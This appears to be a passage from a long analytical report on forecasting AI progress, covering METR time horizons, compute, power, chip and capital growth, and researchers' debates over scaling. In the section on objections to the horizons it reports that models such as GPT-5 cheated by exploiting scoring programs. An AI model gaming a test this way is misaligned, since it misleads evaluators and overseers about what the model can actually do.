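One company's index is limited evidence, and METR attached several warnings to it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of the period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, a lab planning from its own unreleased models may be seeing faster progress than its critics can.

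### METR's time horizons

METR measures capability in a unit that needs less translation, the working time of a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first paid people with relevant expertise to do a range of software and research tasks and timed them. They then ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

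P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives a horizon of h · 4^(−1/b), so a model whose success falls off gradually has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon.

The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter, which is only about a third of a doubling.

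The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the start date used. The table applies METR's three January 2026 doubling times to Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

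The three forecasts use the same measurements, and no statistical rule determines which is right. A long window has more data but gives weight to models that labs built quite differently. A short window reflects current methods, but it contains so few models that one unusual release can change the slope of the trend. Later estimates are close to the middle row. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, which is about sevenfold growth a year. The ECI's 14 points also convert to sevenfold growth, but this is weaker support than it appears because Epoch derived the conversion from METR's data.

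### Objections to the horizons

The most serious technical problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's enlarged set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left too few unsolved to set a firm upper bound. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR largely agrees that the measurements are noisy. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated a month after its release, and METR warns on its page of current horizons that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

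METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published results on the revised set in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This counts against the idea that the earlier trend was only noise near the upper limit of what the old test could measure.

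Cheating is harder to fix with more tasks. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program, and METR has to decide whether that counts as success, failure or a void attempt. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, but a third of those passes are cheats. Counting them puts its 50% horizon above ten hours, and failing them puts it below. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended so much on how it treated cheating that it did not consider the figures robust. Commercial rivalry probably makes this worse, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

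The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% bar because an employer has little use for a worker who fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the same fitted curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. This estimate is crude, because a few broken tasks can distort the top of the curve, but it gives an idea of how far such a model was from working unsupervised.

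The reply is that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If so, requiring more reliability delays each milestone but doesn't change the growth rate. For Opus 4.5, the gap between the two horizons is about 3.4 doublings, or 15 months at a doubling time of 131 days. For Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of about four hours, the gap was at least two doublings. But Marcus is right that nobody has a trend for 95% or 99% reliability, which some jobs need.

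Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its staff's peers. If these people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task, which is possible given how few people attempted the longest ones.

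Witkin also stresses a limitation that METR acknowledges. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and rarely involve other people or agents, resources are seldom tight, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Adding more tasks of this kind would not establish how well a model handles work without these features.

### From test scores to finished work

Field evidence suggests a wide gap between passing a benchmark's tests and writing usable code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench code changes that had passed the automatic tests, either for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions. Maintainers reject people's work too, so not all of these rejections count against the models.

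Labs have begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their completion rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models. These figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours in October, although METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in the spring.

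In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes the comparison at 80% success. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster at the same task. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict.

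OpenAI's other figures make that second claim less convincing. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that lower level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. The real-world horizon seems to be much shorter than the benchmark one, but growing, with reliability lagging behind.

Models have done less well at research that calls for original ideas. METR had six models try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none that held up when checked. Human contestants spend very roughly $2,500 per 1% speed-up. The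 models started from an entry that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so easy gains were scarce. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Finished output can lag even where AI tools clearly help. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, review the code and release the software, and more code doesn't create more users. The finding is weak evidence about what the models can do but directly relevant to a lab's revenue forecast.

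### How far the trend can be extended

The record is good enough for a short-term forecast with a wide margin of error. Forecasts based on METR's slowest and fastest doubling times differ by a factor of about 2.2 after six months, 4.7 after a year and 22 after two years. A lab that orders a gigawatt-scale data centre for use in about two years must therefore plan with forecasts that differ by a factor of roughly 22.

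*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that its author now considers too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the author predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A month later Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in the spring. The author had considered a faster trend but given it too little weight.

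The trend has stayed fairly straight while its causes seem to have changed, so the trend alone doesn't show what caused it. In late 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pre-training has since begun to contribute again. Changes in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the series, and OpenAI had little held-out text to test on. But if he is right, a lab that credited the whole rise to bigger pre-training runs would have been spending on the wrong thing.

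Analysts also disagree about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Marcus credits much of the recent progress on METR's tasks to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. The capability curve is compatible with all three accounts, but they differ in what they imply about how many chips a lab should buy.

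A lab also can't tell from the scores when the trend will end, just as steady gains in an RL run don't show where its ceiling is. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending and labs can no longer expand it so quickly. METR found no sign at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident of that. Both judgements are based on the inputs to training, because the scores don't show how much longer those inputs can grow.

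## Counts and projections of compute, power, data and money

Chips, megawatts and dollars are easier to count than capability, and a lab that knows how fast each of them can grow has some idea of how long a trend in capability can last. The usual method is growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's growth between labour, capital and technology. For a training run, it starts from an identity:

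training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × length of the run

Better algorithms and data count as a multiplier on compute. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, the lab's "effective compute" has doubled, even with the same chips.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their performance and how long they run, so the growth rates of these factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and that performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a factor of 3.4 a year for extra chips and longer runs, both of which cost money. Epoch's separate estimate for the growth in training costs, 3.5 times a year, is nearly the same. In logarithms, where the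 shares add up, about three quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

| Component | Growth per year | Range or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a leading training run | 3.5 times | |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled |
| Training compute (product of the two) | 5 times | 4 to 5 times since 2010 |
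| Algorithms and data | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Effective compute | 50 times | 10 to 250 times |

The figure for algorithms and data is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year, is so wide that it makes much of the accounting unreliable. Algorithms and data would supply 30% of the growth in effective compute at the low end and 71% at the high end. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on LessWrong, gives 6.3 times a year, or 55%. The difference matters to a lab choosing between more researchers and more chips.

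### Why algorithmic progress is so uncertain

Algorithmic progress can't be counted directly, so researchers compare the training compute used by models that perform equally well but came out at different times. This works best for old, public models and a fixed test. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. The compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

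Estimates for language models are higher and much less precise. Ho lists central values from 3 to 20 times a year, with margins of error from 1.1 to 300. Three methods applied to Epoch AI's benchmark data gave 6, 10 and 20. Epoch called its results higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it, which is weak evidence of agreement because few estimates would fall outside margins this wide.

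*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree much better, at 3 to 4 times a year. One is an earlier Epoch figure, and another is a guess by Amodei. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which took the fall in the price of running models and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

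Labs seldom publish their training compute, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released several years apart, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would mean that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold in a year. More complex statistical models avoid such absurd results but require other assumptions. One that Ho co-wrote assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that this assumption might have overstated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

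The sources of the multiplier are also unclear. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks aren't very different in design. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, some of which comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. This kind of gain helps labs that are catching up much more than the leading lab. It may partly explain why MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, gets such a high figure.

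Another part of the gain may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, compares a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, and most of it comes from two changes, the move to Transformers and Chinchilla's new balance of model size and data. Five orders of magnitude is a long way to extrapolate from small experiments. But if the result is even roughly right, much of what looks like progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as labs scale up, and that progress would slow when growth in compute did.

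### The trend that OpenAI found in 2018

Training compute has a better record because researchers can reconstruct it from published details. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charted systems from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero and found a 300,000-fold rise since 2012. On the fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. When a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 10%.

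OpenAI thought that the trend could continue for several more years, but warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. At the time, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. Two months later, in a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) pointed out that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

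If compute had kept growing 11.5 times a year, as on the 2018 curve, it would have multiplied by 300 million in eight years. The hardware for the largest training run in 2026 would then cost tens of trillions of dollars, even if chips had improved as fast per dollar throughout as they have since 2023. Epoch's rate of 5 times a year gives a factor of about 390,000 over the same period. A lab that relied on the 2018 curve would therefore have been right to expect enormous growth but would have overestimated the compute of 2026 nearly 800-fold. Some of the early growth could only happen once, since most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips from 2012 to 2014 and on ten to a hundred from 2014 to 2016.

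### Power and chips

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Epoch examined each input separately and found no compelling reason that any of them would stop this growth before then.

Electrical power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch expects the power demand of leading AI systems to rise 2.1 times a year, a factor of about 41 over five years. Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis and the largest known in 2025, drew about 300 megawatts. At the same growth rate, a site or group of linked sites would draw around 12 gigawatts in 2030. One gigawatt supplies roughly a million American homes. By Epoch's two figures, AI as a whole would use between 1.2% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity. The world can generate that much,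 but a lab needs a great deal of power in one place, and soon. Spreading a training run over several data centres reduces the amount needed at each. By November 2026 the largest sites were approaching a gigawatt, so power had kept up so far.

Chip supply sets a tighter limit. Epoch's *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch later estimated that new chip sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. If runs grow 5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, a run's share of the stock doubles every year, from 2.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2030, which can't happen with several labs competing. The 1,000-fold projection assumes slightly slower growth. One run would then take about a quarter of the stock, which is conceivable for one lab but not for four at once. Longer runs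 would need fewer chips at a time, but a lab that trains for a year ends up with a model built on year-old methods.

Supply has grown a little faster than Epoch AI first expected. TSMC made 1 to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone matched the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings. Counts of operations may understate the supply that matters to customers. On an index that also includes memory and the connections between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times.

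Labs could also take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped developers together hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Outsiders know these holdings only roughly. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s.

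### Data and capital

Training datasets for general models have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, which would multiply their size by about 140 in five years. Under the Chinchilla rule, data should grow as the square root of compute, so a 1,000-fold rise in compute needs only about 32 times as much data. Epoch thinks that public text, images, audio and video will be enough for at least a few more years, but that good human-written text will become scarce.

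The main substitute for human-written text is text that models generate, such as their successful attempts at mathematics or programming problems. People then write problems and checks, which takes far less writing than whole books of solutions. Models need compute to generate the solutions, so a shortage of text adds to the demand for chips. It also costs money. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Synthetic data helps little with work that no program can score, so it could be plentiful in mathematics while other fields face a shortage.

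A cluster for training a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, according to *AI in 2030*, or close to 1% of US output in 2025. Any one model would cost much less, in the billions, because the same hardware would be used for several years and for other work. That price for a cluster no longer looks extraordinary. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this wouldn't meet demand. Epoch later put spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Its August analysis, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

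Continued growth in the total supply of compute is harder to afford than any single cluster. If the computing power of chips sold is to grow 2.5 times a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow about 1.7 times a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would then reach about $8 trillion in 2030, several per cent of world output. A shortage of capital therefore probably won't stop the largest runs in the next year or two, but it will slow the growth of the total supply before 2030 unless AI earns a great deal by then.

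### Lead times

Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, even if they have the money, because a mistake would be ruinous. They would instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because larger orders require slower kinds of construction.

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
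|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applied this estimate to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 each year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. The lead time grows by less than two years over that range, but the delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment, so Epoch's adjusted date is about 2035.

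Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while because a lab can give them a larger share of it. Suppose a lab uses 20% of its chips for its largest run. If the run grows 5 times a year and the stock 2.2 times, the share rises to 45% after one year and passes 100% after two. Epoch accordingly projected that the trend in training compute would last another one to two years. In the meantime, the largest run leaves fewer chips for serving customers and for the small experiments in which researchers find better algorithms.

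Epoch conceded that lead times might lengthen only half as fast. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, a lab can apply for permits before it has the money, and better revenue forecasts would let investors commit without waiting for results. Labs have since expanded faster than the argument suggested. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. It had expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, and now expects it to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. The industry as a whole has slowed, with growth in new computing capacity falling from about 6 times in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024. Labs have grown faster than that by taking a larger share, which they can't do indefinitely.

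### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that the scaling laws show predictable but very poor returns. He set out the core of this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), starting from charts that labs present as good news. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, which means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the compute required by the same factor. The visible improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute, and under Kaplan's law, halving the loss takes a million times as much.

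CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrated the same problem with the pass rate of AI-written programs. Increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%.

Progress has nonetheless been steady because the inputs have grown exponentially. Under Altman's logarithmic formula, if resources go from growing fivefold each year to doubling each year, the yearly gain in intelligence falls to 43% of what it was (log 2 / log 5 = 0.43). If resources rise only by a fixed amount each year, the gains keep shrinking. The scaling law can hold throughout such a slowdown, so a lab that revises its forecast only when the law fails may do so too late.

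Ord applies this to each use of compute. He thinks the gains from pre-training are already slowing, partly for lack of good text. Scaling up RL added little to total compute only because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to RL.

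Inference costs, by contrast, recur with every task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data to calculate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as the software engineers in METR's comparison. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks, half of which it would fail. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of the rise in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending. His sample was small, and he suspects that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models were too high.

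In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", because RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected the contribution of extra compute to AI progress to fall by about half.

### Replies to Ord

Ord argues that more efficient algorithms only reduce the compute needed for each level of capability by a constant factor and leave the poor returns unchanged. That is true of a single improvement, but a threefold reduction every year is exponential growth too, and a lab can get it without buying exponentially more chips. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* calculates that algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware improving 1.4-fold would together multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. At present, with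 training compute growing fivefold a year and the same algorithmic progress, a tenfold rise takes about ten months. Progress would continue at roughly half its current speed, or about 70% with Ho's figure of tenfold a year for algorithms. Both speeds are too optimistic if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because the gains would then shrink along with the growth in compute.

Labs may also find new things to scale. Ord accepts this, comparing it to a long trend made of successive S-curves, but he doesn't think anyone can count on the next one arriving in time. Labs have found something new to scale at least once. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Capability has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, even though, as Ho notes, training compute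 grew little in the year to February 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show the small slowdown that Ord expected for 2026. He had warned that benchmarks might miss it, because they mostly cover tasks that labs can check automatically and take little account of cost. His main forecast is for 2027 and has yet to be tested.

For a lab, the most important reply is that revenue may grow as fast as costs. Ord grants that poor technical returns can still bring excellent financial returns. Epoch AI found that, since each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, that revenue had grown 3.4 times a year at OpenAI and 10 times a year at Anthropic, though Anthropic's growth slowed to 7 times a year from July 2025. Both companies' revenue has thus grown faster than their spending on compute, and as long as that lasts, revenue can largely pay for the growth in compute.

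OpenAI has presented charts in which its compute and its revenue each triple every year as evidence that compute produces revenue. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and he doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. Counts of chips and power indicate that much larger training runs are physically possible until about 2030, and that investors can probably finance them for the next year or two, but these counts can't settle the disagreement. Whether the runs will be profitable depends on what customers would spend on a more capable model, and the figures so far come from years in which demand exceeded supply.

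## Theoretical arguments that progress will stall or speed up

Several well-known researchers think the AI industry is scaling the wrong method, a problem that more chips, power and money wouldn't fix. Others expect AI systems to take over so much of the research that progress will outpace today's trends. Both groups argue mainly from how these systems learn and how research works, so trend lines alone can't refute them. Most of the sceptics make a narrower claim than their slogans suggest. They reject the idea that present methods are enough to reach human-level intelligence, but those methods could fall short of that and still improve for years.

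### Imitation and experience

Sutton thinks language models are a poor starting point, although labs often cite his *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that these models learn from records of what people said, whereas an animal acts, observes the result and adjusts. A language model can therefore predict what a person would say but, in his view, not what would happen. It has no goal in the world, so nothing in its training on text defines a right answer. Its weights also stay the same when a user reacts unexpectedly.

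Patel objected that RL does supply a goal, and that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a program can work out the consequences of a step in a proof, but has to learn from experience what an action in the physical world will do.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they describe their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world contains many other agents and is too complex for any one of them to model fully. Each agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations that suit its own surroundings and keep revising them. No training set can cover every client, workplace and machine in advance. They argue that engineers can't solve this by generating data, because they have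 to know what to generate. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, someone would first have to work out what good training data looked like, while a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that help.

Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation can prepare a model to learn from experience. A model has to succeed occasionally before RL can improve it, and imitating people gets it to that point. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation into a dead end. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

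Sutton grants that a lab could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience. But he says that researchers who started that way in the past became attached to the human knowledge and lost to those who relied on more scalable methods. This history is a reason to doubt the approach, but it does little to explain why the approach would fail again, and labs have already shifted a good deal of compute from predicting text to RL.

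His more specific complaint is that a model stops learning once a lab releases it. Simply continuing to train on each new example would damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be fixed. He would give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move, and use an algorithm called continual backprop to keep adding new units with random weights. Javed doubts that a lab could convert an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. If he is right, a breakthrough in continual learning might make a lab's trained models lose their value, though its chips would keep theirs.

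Sutton expects language models to hit a ceiling because the internet holds a finite amount of data. He doesn't expect AI as a whole to stall, because he thinks methods that learn from experience will overtake language models.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and a former head of AI research at Meta, makes a related argument for training systems to predict the world from video and other sensory data, instead of predicting the next word. People rarely write down what they know about how objects move and break, so a model that learns from text has to pick it up indirectly. In the designs LeCun favours, a network predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable details. It can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He too claims that predicting text is not enough, since a text predictor could keep getting better at text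 without ever acquiring this ability.

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever, who brought up this example in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), thinks it shows less than it seems to. He says he could already recognise cars well enough to drive by the age of five. The ten hours therefore build on years of seeing and on whatever evolution contributed to human vision.

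### Trillions of words

The argument from sample efficiency is that people learn many things better than models do, from far less data. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much.

In *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei conceded to Patel that this is a real puzzle, though he guesses that it doesn't matter. A model starts from random weights, while a brain starts with structure that evolution built. In his view, pre-training and RL fall somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, so comparing them with one childhood is misleading. He adds that models also learn within their context, the text they can take in at once, where they adapt to new examples without any change to their weights. A context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or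 weeks to read.

Sutskever argues that evolution explains only part of the human advantage in learning. It may have helped people a great deal with vision and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which they also learn efficiently. He infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge. Evolution could have produced that too, and training would then have to discover a good learning method along with the facts. Models' ability to learn in context suggests that training partly does this. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human advantage harder to copy.

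Where data are plentiful, poor sample efficiency mainly raises a lab's training costs, because the lab can train a model once and then make as many copies as it likes. Where data are scarce, it limits what the model can learn. Patel gives the example of a video editor who spends six months learning Patel's tastes and those of his audience. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model could read the history of edits, look up reactions online and ask questions. He notes that people who use coding agents seldom complain that the model is new to the job, because it can read the whole codebase. Patel replies that programmers are unusual in writing down most of what a newcomer needs to know.

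Patel also pointed out that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had since stayed about the same, and that users report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei calls this an engineering problem of training on long contexts and finding enough memory to serve them. He sees a good chance that within a year or two labs will also solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning as it works. He thinks existing training and contexts "may just be enough" without it, but he isn't certain and says there may be gaps.

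### Does training on some tasks help with others?

Patel asked why labs pay for RL environments that teach a model to use particular programs if the model could learn on the job. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to broaden the training. He expects RL to generalise as GPT-2 did, once labs have moved from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found mixed results after RL on mathematics alone, but these are weak evidence against his view because the training was narrow.

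Sutskever is less optimistic. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after only 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student because labs collect every contest problem they can find and then create more. He suspects that researchers also, without quite meaning to, choose RL tasks that resemble the public benchmarks, so scores rise faster than usefulness. This would explain why a model can pass very hard tests and still respond to a bug by introducing another, then fix the second by restoring the first.

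These failures are part of what Sutskever meant when he said that an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research. According to The Decoder, he accepts that scaling will keep producing gains. But he thinks labs could use their compute better. In ordinary RL, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function would let it learn sooner by estimating how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thinks value functions would make RL more efficient but wouldn't fix the deeper problem of generalisation.

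Sutskever also argues that finding the missing idea may not require the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that researchers adopted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas still has to find out which ones work at scale, so a lab that believed Sutskever might need fewer chips to look for ideas but still need many to test them.

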